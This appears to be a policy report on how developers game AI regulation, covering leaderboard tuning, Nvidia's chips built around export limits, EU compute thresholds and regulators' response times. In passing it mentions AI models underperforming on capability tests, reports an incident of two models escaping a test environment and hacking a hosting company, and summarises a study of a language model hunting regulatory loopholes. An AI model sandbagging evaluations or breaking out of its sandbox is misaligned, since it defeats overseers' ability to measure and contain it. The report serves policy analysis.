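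In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on LMArena. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not to the version people could download. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made this clearer. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions.

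Submitting the experimental version was closer to using a loophole than to cheating, because Meta had mentioned that version in its announcement and the site's rules did not clearly require developers to submit the same model they released.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then examined LMArena more widely, using about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

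Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 27 will be about 2 standard deviations too high. To see how much luck affected the scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052.

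Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4 per cent of the data from LMArena and Google's 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. Developers can train on this data. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of LMArena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

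LMArena disputed the study, objecting that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the training result does not show what would happen with human voters. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. The evidence for private testing is stronger than the evidence for how much it distorted the rankings.

### When a high score brings duties

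The incentive reverses if a high score brings legal duties. The same company might want the highest possible score on a public coding benchmark and a low one on a regulator's test of hacking. A developer near the cut-off would prefer a result just below it. AI models can underperform on tests, and the developer would have no reason to correct a test that underrated its model.

Benchmarks are only one of the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, and no current law uses a benchmark score alone to trigger regulation. There is therefore no record yet of how developers would respond to such a rule. The closest evidence comes from racing, and even there officials have rarely been able to show that anyone held back deliberately.

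AI developers have one reason not to make their models look weak, because they have to sell them. A company can't easily tell customers that its model is an excellent programmer while telling a regulator that it can barely write code. This discourages companies from understating abilities that customers pay for, but it does little to stop them from understating a model's knowledge of biological weapons, where a low score loses them no sales.

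### What a capability trigger would need

A regulator would first need held-out tests, whose questions developers have not seen. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of memorising the old ones. The study dealt with inflated scores, but keeping questions secret also makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model to score low. Secrecy can't guarantee that the model performs as well as it can.

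Held-out tests are expensive because they must be large as well as secret. Suppose duties begin at a score of 70 per cent and a model's true ability is 72 per cent. On a 500-question test, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the model would fall below the threshold by chance about 16 per cent of the time. A 2,000-question test would reduce that to about 2 per cent. If each question took a specialist five hours to write and check at $100 an hour, the larger test would cost $1 million. The regulator would also have to replace questions as they leaked. Outsiders could not judge the quality of the secret questions, much as they can no longer check the balance figures in endurance racing.

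The tests also need independent testers. The FIA can rate engines because it collects its own data from cars on the track. A regulator that relied on a developer's test report would be trusting the company that gains most from a low score. An outside tester would need more access than an ordinary customer has, including a version of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. Giving outsiders that version creates a risk of theft or misuse, so the tester needs good security as well as technical staff. A tester is not very independent if the developer pays it and can choose another one next time.

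A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries, so the law would have to require the developer to provide more than access. The developer would also have to help bring out the model's full performance, for example by supplying its best tools and allowing the longest reasoning that customers can buy. This can cost far more than an ordinary test. At 10 cents an answer, 2,000 questions cost $200, but at a thousand times the computation they would cost $200,000. The tester may also want to repeat them with different tools.

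Such a duty also needs a limit, since testers can always try another method. A regulator could fix a testing budget in advance and list the tools to include, then compare the results with what the model does after release, as IMSA did when the Lamborghinis raced. But IMSA's rule would be harsh for AI developers. Users often find ways to get more from a model that its developer did not know about, and a fine for any performance "beyond the expected result" would punish the developer for what users discovered. A fairer response would be to retest the model, apply the heavier duties from then on, and fine only developers who hid what they knew.

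The choice of what to test also matters. The FIA measured combustion power accurately, by its own account, and still gave extra upgrades to the team that was winning. A regulator that tested only one dangerous ability could likewise measure it accurately and misjudge how dangerous a model is overall. Setting several levels of duty would reduce what a developer gains by scoring just under any one of them. Formula 1's bands do this for spending, where a manufacturer that goes from 3.9 to 4.1 per cent behind may spend up to $1.65 million more per period. The bands work less well for upgrades, because the same change doubles the number the manufacturer receives.

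## Have companies already designed products around a compute limit?

Chipmakers have designed products around compute limits. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has designed at least three products to fall below the published limits. The limits apply to a chip's speed, in operations per second, while AI laws count the total operations used in training. But both use computing as a proxy for what somebody could do with it, so Nvidia's chips are the closest real case to a developer engineering around an AI threshold. There is much less evidence about whether any developer has done that.

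### An earlier limit on computers

In the 1990s the United States used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, to decide which computers needed an export licence. The limit applied to each machine separately, so as ordinary computers and networks improved, a buyer could link many machines below the limit and approach the speed of one above it.

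Linked machines do worse on jobs that make processors exchange data constantly, so the workaround depended on fast connections. Training a large AI model is such a job, which is presumably why the 2022 rule on AI chips limited connection speed as well as calculation speed.

### The A800 and the H800

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released the rule on 7 October 2022, and its limits on chips took effect on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

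- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes (GB) a second or more, adding both directions together.
- Its performance score was 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.

The bureau would normally refuse a licence. But a chip needed one only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the rule by missing just one. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had the same weakness, because it covered only models that passed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold.

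Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 GB a second. Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers. According to TechPowerUp, it differed from the A100 only in its transfer rate, which was 400 GB a second. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) found Chinese sellers advertising the A800, and Nvidia then confirmed the chip on 7 November, 31 days after the bureau released the rule.

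Nvidia had begun producing the A800 earlier, in the third quarter, according to a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, who said the chip "meets the US government's clear test for reduced export control". The government was evidently restricting sales before it published the rule, since Nvidia's rival AMD had said in September that it could no longer sell one of its chips to China. Nvidia also had a strong reason to hurry, because it had been expecting $400 million in quarterly sales, according to Fortune (2023).

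In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100. The version for China, the H800, exchanged data at 300 GB a second, half the rate of the comparable H100. Slowing the connections let Nvidia keep most of the chip's value, whereas complying by slowing its calculations would have required a drastic cut, because the H100's performance score was more than twice the limit.

DeepSeek trained V3, a model close to the frontier, on H800s, although TechPowerUp had expected the slower connections to hold back the training of large models. DeepSeek's engineers had to arrange the work so that the chips exchanged less data, which took effort.

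### The 2023 rule and the H20

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some chips the rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, dropped the condition on transfer rates and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800.

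If the rule had limited only the score, buyers could have used the workaround of the 1990s and linked a larger number of smaller chips. The bureau therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip also fell into the strictest class if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. If a designer divided an 810 mm² chip with a score of 4,800 into three equal chips, each would have a score of 1,600 and an area of 270 mm². Its density would still be about 5.93, so it would still need a licence.

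Below this class the bureau created a milder one. It covered data-centre chips with:

- a score from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

Exporters could send these to China after notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to object. The rule exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were not "designed or marketed" for data centres. This spared gaming hardware but required officials to judge what a chip was for, much as the 1978 rules had required motorsport officials to judge the purpose of Brabham's fan.

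Nvidia responded with the H20, launched in 2024. It performs up to 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. It fell just outside even the milder class, missing the first test by 32 points of score and the second by about 0.3 of density.

The H20 is a less clear example of a loophole than the A800. Its score was only 15 per cent of that of the H200, a faster Nvidia chip of the same generation, so it was about as weak for training as the rule required. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so the H20 was much better at inference than one would expect from its score.

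On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It kept the revenue from those sales, as most racing teams kept their results after a part was banned. But it also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, far more than a banned part costs a racing team.

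### Licences since 2025

The government then relaxed its policy, more because of trade than chip design. In July, during a trade truce with China, it signalled that it might allow H20 sales (Fortune, 2025). It granted licences in August, according to Nvidia. On 8 December President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government (JD Supra).

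The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip like the H200 still needs a licence, but the bureau now considers each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives scores of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X.

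The bureau seems to have written the rule to fit the MI325X, which is within 1 per cent of the limit, so this is probably not another case of a chip designed to fit a rule. The rule names the MI325X as an example and covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. A company therefore cannot repeat what Nvidia did in 2022, because a new chip built to score 20,999 would not qualify.

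Other conditions make it harder to misdescribe a chip. An independent American laboratory must test samples that it chooses from each shipment, and the applicant must explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. A separate condition limits a chip's sales to China to half its sales in the United States.

The looser limit did not lead to steady trade. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, because China was rationing them with its own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

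### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also get round the export limit without any special chip by renting computing power in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned reports of this in its October 2023 rule and asked for comments on how to deal with it. A rule against it took effect on 19 November 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is a performance score of 12 million, the combined score of about 760 H200s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

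The bureau adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing its chips among connected buildings. A customer might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster was already advising operators with several sites to check whether the rule would count those sites together.

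Smuggling is a separate problem. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If the suspicion is correct, Megaspeed cheated, and no change to the performance limits would have prevented it.

The table shows the time from each limit to the first known workaround, and from that workaround to the fix. The exact launch dates of the H800 and H20 are uncertain, so their rows give ranges based on the launch year.

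| Way round the limit | Limit published | First known use | Repair took effect | Limit to first use (days) | Response time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 7 October 2022 | 7 November 2022 | 17 November 2023 | 31 | 375 |
| H800 | 7 October 2022 | 2023 | 17 November 2023 | at least 86 | at most 320 |
| H20 | 25 October 2023 | 2024 | 9 April 2025 | at least 68 | 99 to 464 |
| Renting abroad | 7 October 2022 | by 25 October 2023 | 19 November 2026 | at most 383 | at least 1,121 |

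The A800 stayed outside the rule for about twice the median response time in the racing cases. Slow detection can't explain the delay, because Nvidia confirmed the chip's existence and purpose within weeks.

### Has any AI developer done the same?

There is little evidence, because many developers keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. A chip's specifications, by contrast, appear in its sales brochure.

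A model with slightly less compute than a threshold is weak evidence of avoidance. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But Meta released it alongside the 405-billion-parameter version, which is well over the threshold, so the company was evidently not trying to stay out of the systemic-risk class. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold, which is too little to suggest that DeepSeek was aiming to stay just under it. Limited access to chips is a simpler explanation.

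If many developers were deliberately staying below 10^25, there should be an unusual number of models just below that threshold and a gap just above it. Epoch AI's database of notable models is the obvious place to check for this pattern. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used the database to forecast how many models the thresholds would cover. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

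Kumar and Manning did not test for clustering, and their data would not suit such a test. They based their forecast on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, before the AI Act came into force. The database includes only models that are notable in some way, such as being widely cited or expensive to train, so ordinary models below the frontier are more likely to be missing. They do suggest that their forecast might be too high because regulation could make developers less willing to release models above a threshold, but they don't claim to have observed this.

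A newer dataset would still contain few models near the line. Suppose there were ten, each equally likely to fall on either side if the law had no effect. Eight or more would fall below it by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Errors in the estimates would make any pattern even harder to see, because the two usual formulas can put the same model on opposite sides of the line. The test should become easier as models accumulate. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

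Companies have had even less opportunity to avoid the 10^26 threshold. A federal rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of some models above it. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the relevant part in November 2026. California's law has applied only since January 2026.

A developer can also avoid European duties by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The compute threshold was probably not the reason, because Meta had already offered Europeans its much larger 405-billion-parameter text model, which was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute.

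### Telling avoidance from thrift

Even a clear cluster below 10^25 would leave the motive uncertain, since distillation, better algorithms and most other ways to lower the compute count also save money. Nvidia's motive for making the A800 was clear, partly because the company stated it and partly because the chip made no sense otherwise. Its slower connections between chips didn't benefit customers, and customers elsewhere could buy the A100.

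The equivalent in AI would be a choice that lowers the count but leaves the developer worse off in every other way. For example, a developer might:

- stop a training run just short of 10^25 when its own projections show that more training would be worth the cost
- give its synthetic data away to rivals just to qualify for the EU exemption
- pay people to write training material that a model could have generated more cheaply.

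Every developer wants cheap training, but only those that sell in Europe gain from keeping a model below the 10^25 threshold. If models clustered just below it among companies that sell in Europe but not among the rest, saving money would be a poor explanation. It would be even less convincing if the European Commission changed the threshold and the cluster moved with it.

The most direct evidence would be a training plan that gives the threshold as the reason for the size of the run. An employee could send such a plan to the Commission through its whistleblower channel.

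## How quickly can AI regulators change a threshold?

The European Commission can change how developers count compute in about three months, but changing the 10^25 threshold would probably take six to nine months. In the United States, an export rule can take effect in a day, while changing a state law can take a year or more. As far as the public record shows, no regulator has yet raised or lowered a training-compute threshold already in force.

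### The EU's three routes

Guidelines are the quickest route because the European Commission needs nobody else's consent. It opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models on 22 April 2025, showed the member states a draft on 30 June and approved the final text on 18 July, 87 days after the consultation opened. In that time the Commission also raised the guide figure to 10^23 from the lower value it had first proposed, because it had decided that several of its smaller example models were non-commercial research projects, which the law was not meant to cover.

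The Commission can't use guidelines to change the 10^25 threshold, which is in the Act. But it can use them to set out which operations count towards the threshold, and that can matter just as much. If the Commission deleted the exemption for a parent's training, the count for the distilled model described earlier would rise from 7.9 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. However, the new counting rule would only be the regulator's interpretation, like a Formula 1 technical directive, and a provider could challenge it in court.

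The Commission can change the figure itself only through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law after Parliament and the Council of member state governments have passed it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the procedure in Articles 51 and 97. The Commission consults experts named by each member state, adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either body has three months to block it and can extend that period by three more. The act can take effect sooner if both say they won't object.

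The Act sets no time limit for drafting. If drafting took as long as it did for the guidelines, the whole procedure would take about six months, or nine with the extension. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for checking whether an update is needed. By contrast, the Commission must review the list of banned AI practices every year. The first general review of the Act is not due until August 2029. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 30 July 2026, two years after the Act came into force.

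The third route is a new regulation that amends the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force 250 days after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and a delegated act might take at least as long. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026 and, after a deal with the Council, adopted the final text on 16 June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

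That is fast for EU legislation, since the original Act took more than three years. Lawmakers had a deadline of 2 August, when the rules on high-risk AI systems that the omnibus postponed would otherwise have applied. The omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold, and a regulation that only adjusted a compute threshold would have no such deadline. Companies facing new duties might also lobby to slow it down.

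Technical standards have taken even longer. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed two deadlines and did not publish the first standard until October 2026. A standard for counting compute, which the Commission has not yet requested, could take just as long.

### State laws and export rules

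California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department can't change the definitions itself. The legislature would have to pass a bill, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first recommendations are due.

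New York's amendments to the RAISE Act narrowed what its compute threshold covers but kept the figure of 10^26. They came only about three months after the original signing, before any of the act's duties applied, because lawmakers had already agreed to them.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can act fastest, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China took effect on the day of publication. But the bureau took more than a year to close the loophole that let Nvidia sell its A800 chip to China.

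| Instrument | Who must agree | Time needed | Used to change a training-compute threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | 87 days (measured) | Yes, the 10^23 guide figure, while still in draft |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 6–9 months (estimate) | No |
| EU amending regulation | Parliament and the Council | 250 days (measured) | No |
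| California law | Legislature and governor | About a year after a recommendation (estimate) | No |
| New York law | Legislature and governor | About 3 months, with a deal already made | Its coverage, but not the figure |
| US export rule | The bureau | As little as a day once drafted | One on models above 10^26, withdrawn without being enforced |

The times in the table start when a regulator begins a formal procedure. The racing response times, with a median of 189 days, start when a team first used the loophole, so they also include the time it took to notice the problem and decide what to do. AI regulators' times would be longer if they were measured the same way.

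### Enforcement capacity in Europe

A regulator also has to find out that a threshold isn't working, which depends on what it can inspect. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers and evaluate their models, with outside experts if needed, and it can ask for access to a model and its source code. The Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Before fining a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply.

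The AI Office has less power to evaluate models just below the threshold. Under Article 92, it may investigate systemic risks only in models already classed as systemic-risk. It can evaluate other general-purpose models only to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, and only if the documents it has obtained are not enough. This makes it hard for the office to test a capable model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, even though test results would be the best evidence for designating the model as systemic-risk. The office might argue that it was checking whether the provider should have notified the Commission, but the Commission has said it does not expect notification from providers of models below 10^25 FLOP.

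The office also has few people for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests followed several security incidents, including one OpenAI confirmed in July, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

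On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the questions published so far concerns training compute.

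These are reasonable priorities for a small office after a summer of incidents, but they leave it relying on the compute figures that providers report. Martino Lena (2026) makes a related complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that providers still largely decide what counts as a conclusive safety evaluation and when to stop testing. Compute is easier to check in principle because the Commission has defined what to count. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

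### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As algorithms improve, models below the threshold become more capable. Meanwhile, the largest training runs grow, so the threshold covers more models that are well behind the frontier.

A simple calculation shows how fast this happens. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the rate used earlier, then after t months a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using:

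10^25 × 2^(−t/9)

Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used to train frontier models. The largest 2024 run in their data used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table starts in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, and is based on an assumed growth rate of 4.5 times a year. The later figures in the last column are projections.

| August of | Compute needed to match 10^25 FLOP in 2024 | Largest training run |
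|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^25 | 4 times the threshold |
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 17 times |
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 77 times |
| 2027 | 6.3 × 10^23 | about 350 times |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^23 | about 1,600 times |

By August 2029, when the first general review of the Act is due, a model trained with about 10^23 FLOP would be as capable as one that had only just entered the systemic-risk class in 2024. The Act's guide figure for general-purpose models is also 10^23 FLOP.

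The cost falls in the same proportion, from the $14 million calculated earlier for 10^25 operations to about $1.6 million by December 2026. This estimate leaves out cheaper chips and distillation, so the real cost has probably fallen faster.

The two trends would require opposite changes to the threshold. The Commission would have to cut it by about 60 per cent a year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it four- or fivefold a year to cover only models near the frontier. The Act gives some support to both approaches. Its concern with serious harm favours a lower threshold, because a model does not become safer when a rival trains a bigger one. But the Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models grow. The Commission therefore has to decide the threshold's purpose before it can calculate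 a new figure.

The Commission would also have to choose a figure that allows for AI progress before the change takes effect. Over the nine months a delegated act takes, algorithmic efficiency would double and the largest training run would roughly triple. A figure that was right when drafting began would be off by a factor of two or three when it took effect, and the Commission would need to start again at once.

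New models also appear much faster than the Commission can finish a delegated act. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, developers release 14 to 16 models a year that are trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, or about one every three and a half weeks. About 11 would come out during a nine-month procedure.

In the same forecast, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays roughly level through 2028, so a threshold defined relative to that run would keep the regulator's workload steady without repeated amendments. But developers often keep their compute secret, so a company might not know whether its model was covered. A relative threshold would also end a developer's duties for a model once others had trained larger ones, even if the model was still dangerous.

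### How many models will pass 10^25?

If the threshold stays fixed, the number of models above it should rise quickly. Kumar and Manning expected the total compute that companies use for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release, and divided this share among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They projected a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 and the range was 45 to 148.

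Not all of these would have duties under the AI Act, since some will never reach the European market and others may be too narrow to count as general-purpose. But the real total could be higher because of the gaps in the database described earlier.

It is too early to test the forecast properly. If the number has grown at a steady percentage rate from about 30 in April 2025 towards the forecast range, it should now be between about 50 and 85, with a central figure of 65. There seems to be no official count to compare with this, and Bertuzzi's report that tens of models are nearing the threshold is too vague to confirm it.

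Even the central forecast of 165 models would strain the AI Office. In April 2025, fewer models were above the threshold than the evaluation unit now has staff. With 165, each member of a 36-person unit would have four or five to watch, although models from the same provider would often share documents and safety tests.

### Using AI to search for loopholes

AI may also speed up the search for loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes strategies under written rules. Thirty-two are based on real regulations that authorities later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments and tested whether the model would find the same loopholes. They invented the loopholes in the other 40 settings, half of which take place in fictional worlds.

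The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning. They gave it the rules and explained how the simulation would score results, but didn't tell it to look for loopholes. A second AI model determined each strategy's outcome, and higher-scoring strategies earned higher rewards. Whenever a strategy succeeded by using a loophole, the system wrote a patch for it and added that to the rules for the next round.

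In the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that the real authorities had closed. About 91 per cent of the strategies it found there matched one of the historical amendments. Sampling many answers from the untrained model found 54 per cent of the loopholes with the same number of attempts, so training was not essential. The model was fairly small, with 30 billion parameters, so far more organisations than the leading AI companies could run a search like this.

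Patches often closed only the simplest version of a loophole, and the model went on to search for subtler ones. A regulator that amends a rule every six to nine months would struggle to keep up with an opponent that searches the new text for loopholes as soon as it appears.

The study gives only limited evidence about real institutions. Its simulations reduce each one to a fixed list of possible actions, and nobody tried the strategies on an actual regulator, which could investigate or reject an argument. An AI model judged whether a strategy matched a historical loophole. It agreed with the human verdict in 93 of 100 sampled cases, but the two people who first labelled those cases agreed in only 83 per cent. The model's original training text may also have included accounts of some of the real loopholes, in which case it was partly reproducing them. The study has no timings for human lawyers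 on the same task, so its results do not show how much faster AI would be.

Regulators could use the same method. The Commission could have a model search a draft of its counting rules for loopholes during the consultation, while the rules are still easy to correct. Even if the model found none, the draft could still contain some, because the trained model still missed nearly 39 per cent of the historical loopholes.

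## Which kinds of rule are hardest to engineer around?

If a small language model can rediscover most of the loopholes in old regulations, a regulator that closes them one at a time will always be behind. It could instead write less precise rules, which leave less wording to exploit but are harder to follow.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which are precise commands such as a speed limit, from standards, which are broad ones such as a duty to drive safely. Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards* that the difference is timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later.

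Lawmakers settle what a rule requires when they write it, but people have to interpret a standard every time they apply it. Thousands of AI developers need to know whether a law covers them, so a numerical threshold suits that question better. Only about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, so a regulator could judge the most powerful ones individually. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. Its standard is "high impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than a set amount of compute is presumed to meet it.

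The United States may be closer to a pure standard. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 policy plan from the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't design a model to fall just outside criteria they have never seen, but honest developers also have no way to design for compliance.

### How companies game a broad standard

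Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan argued in 1991 that law based on purpose can also be gamed. McBarnet developed the argument in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), using evidence from British tax and company accounts.

British companies had to include the debts of their subsidiaries in their group accounts. The Companies Act 1985 defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could therefore set up a company with its bank in which each owned half the shares and appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each. The parent controlled the board's decisions without meeting either test, and the new company's debts stayed out of the group accounts.

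In 1989 Parliament replaced this definition with a broad one that depended on whether the parent actually exercised control, and deliberately did not define control further. Companies responded by setting up 50-50 joint ventures in which, they said, neither side had control, so the ventures' debts appeared in neither owner's accounts.

Standards also tend to turn back into rules. When Britain's accounting regulator required companies to report the substance of their transactions, companies demanded guidance, and some then treated the worked examples in it as new rules. In a leading tax case, judges rejected a chain of transactions that had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Tax planners later designed schemes that had a business purpose, recorded in the minutes, and took longer to complete.

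Regulators may also be afraid to use a broad power. The panel that enforced the accounting rules could reject accounts that followed the letter of the rules but were not "true and fair", but by 2001 it had never done so to stop a loophole. Losing in court would have encouraged other companies, and even a victory would have given them a judgment to study. McBarnet acknowledges that uncertainty can deter companies but warns that the effect fades if the regulator never acts.

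### Forbidding the defeat of a rule's purpose

A law could forbid developers from arranging a training run to avoid the law's requirements. The regulator would then have to prove motive, which racing officials have done badly. In 2011 the FIA tried to distinguish engine settings meant for aerodynamics from those meant for reliability, and gave up after one race. Red Bull also had no proof when it accused Brawn of breaking the narrow anti-circumvention clause in the diffuser rules.

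Clauses that cover anything with a given effect have worked better. Renault lost its mass damper because the rule covered any part "influencing" aerodynamic performance, whatever its main purpose. The FIA's 2026 ban covers any device that "is designed or functions to" raise compression. An AI law could similarly cover any model that gets most of its ability from a parent model above the compute threshold, whether or not the developer was trying to avoid the law.

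However, such a clause would also cover developers who distil models only to save money, and they would not know in advance how much distillation was too much. McBarnet found that tax advisers attacked broad powers as uncertain and arbitrary.

In comments from the Institute for Law & AI titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest a purpose clause that restrains the regulator rather than developers. The clause would let an agency update a threshold only to cover the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. This would not stop a developer from exploiting a loophole, but it might persuade legislators to let the agency close it quickly.

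### Testing under conditions of use

When something can pass a test but behave differently in use, the direct fix is to make the test more realistic. The FIA heated engines for testing and tightened its limits on how far wings may bend, but the results in both cases were too mixed to show how well this worked. For AI, the tester would run the model with the longest reasoning and best tools available to customers.

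Someone still has to decide which models to test, because testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be "a death knell for many startups", according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. Testing before release may also be too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect dangerous properties to appear during training, when they are hardest to detect.

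### A presumption backed by designation

The European Commission can designate a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the heavier duties by staying just under that threshold. The nearest case in Formula 1 is the 1978 ban on fans, which was imposed even though nobody had ruled the Brabham fan car illegal.

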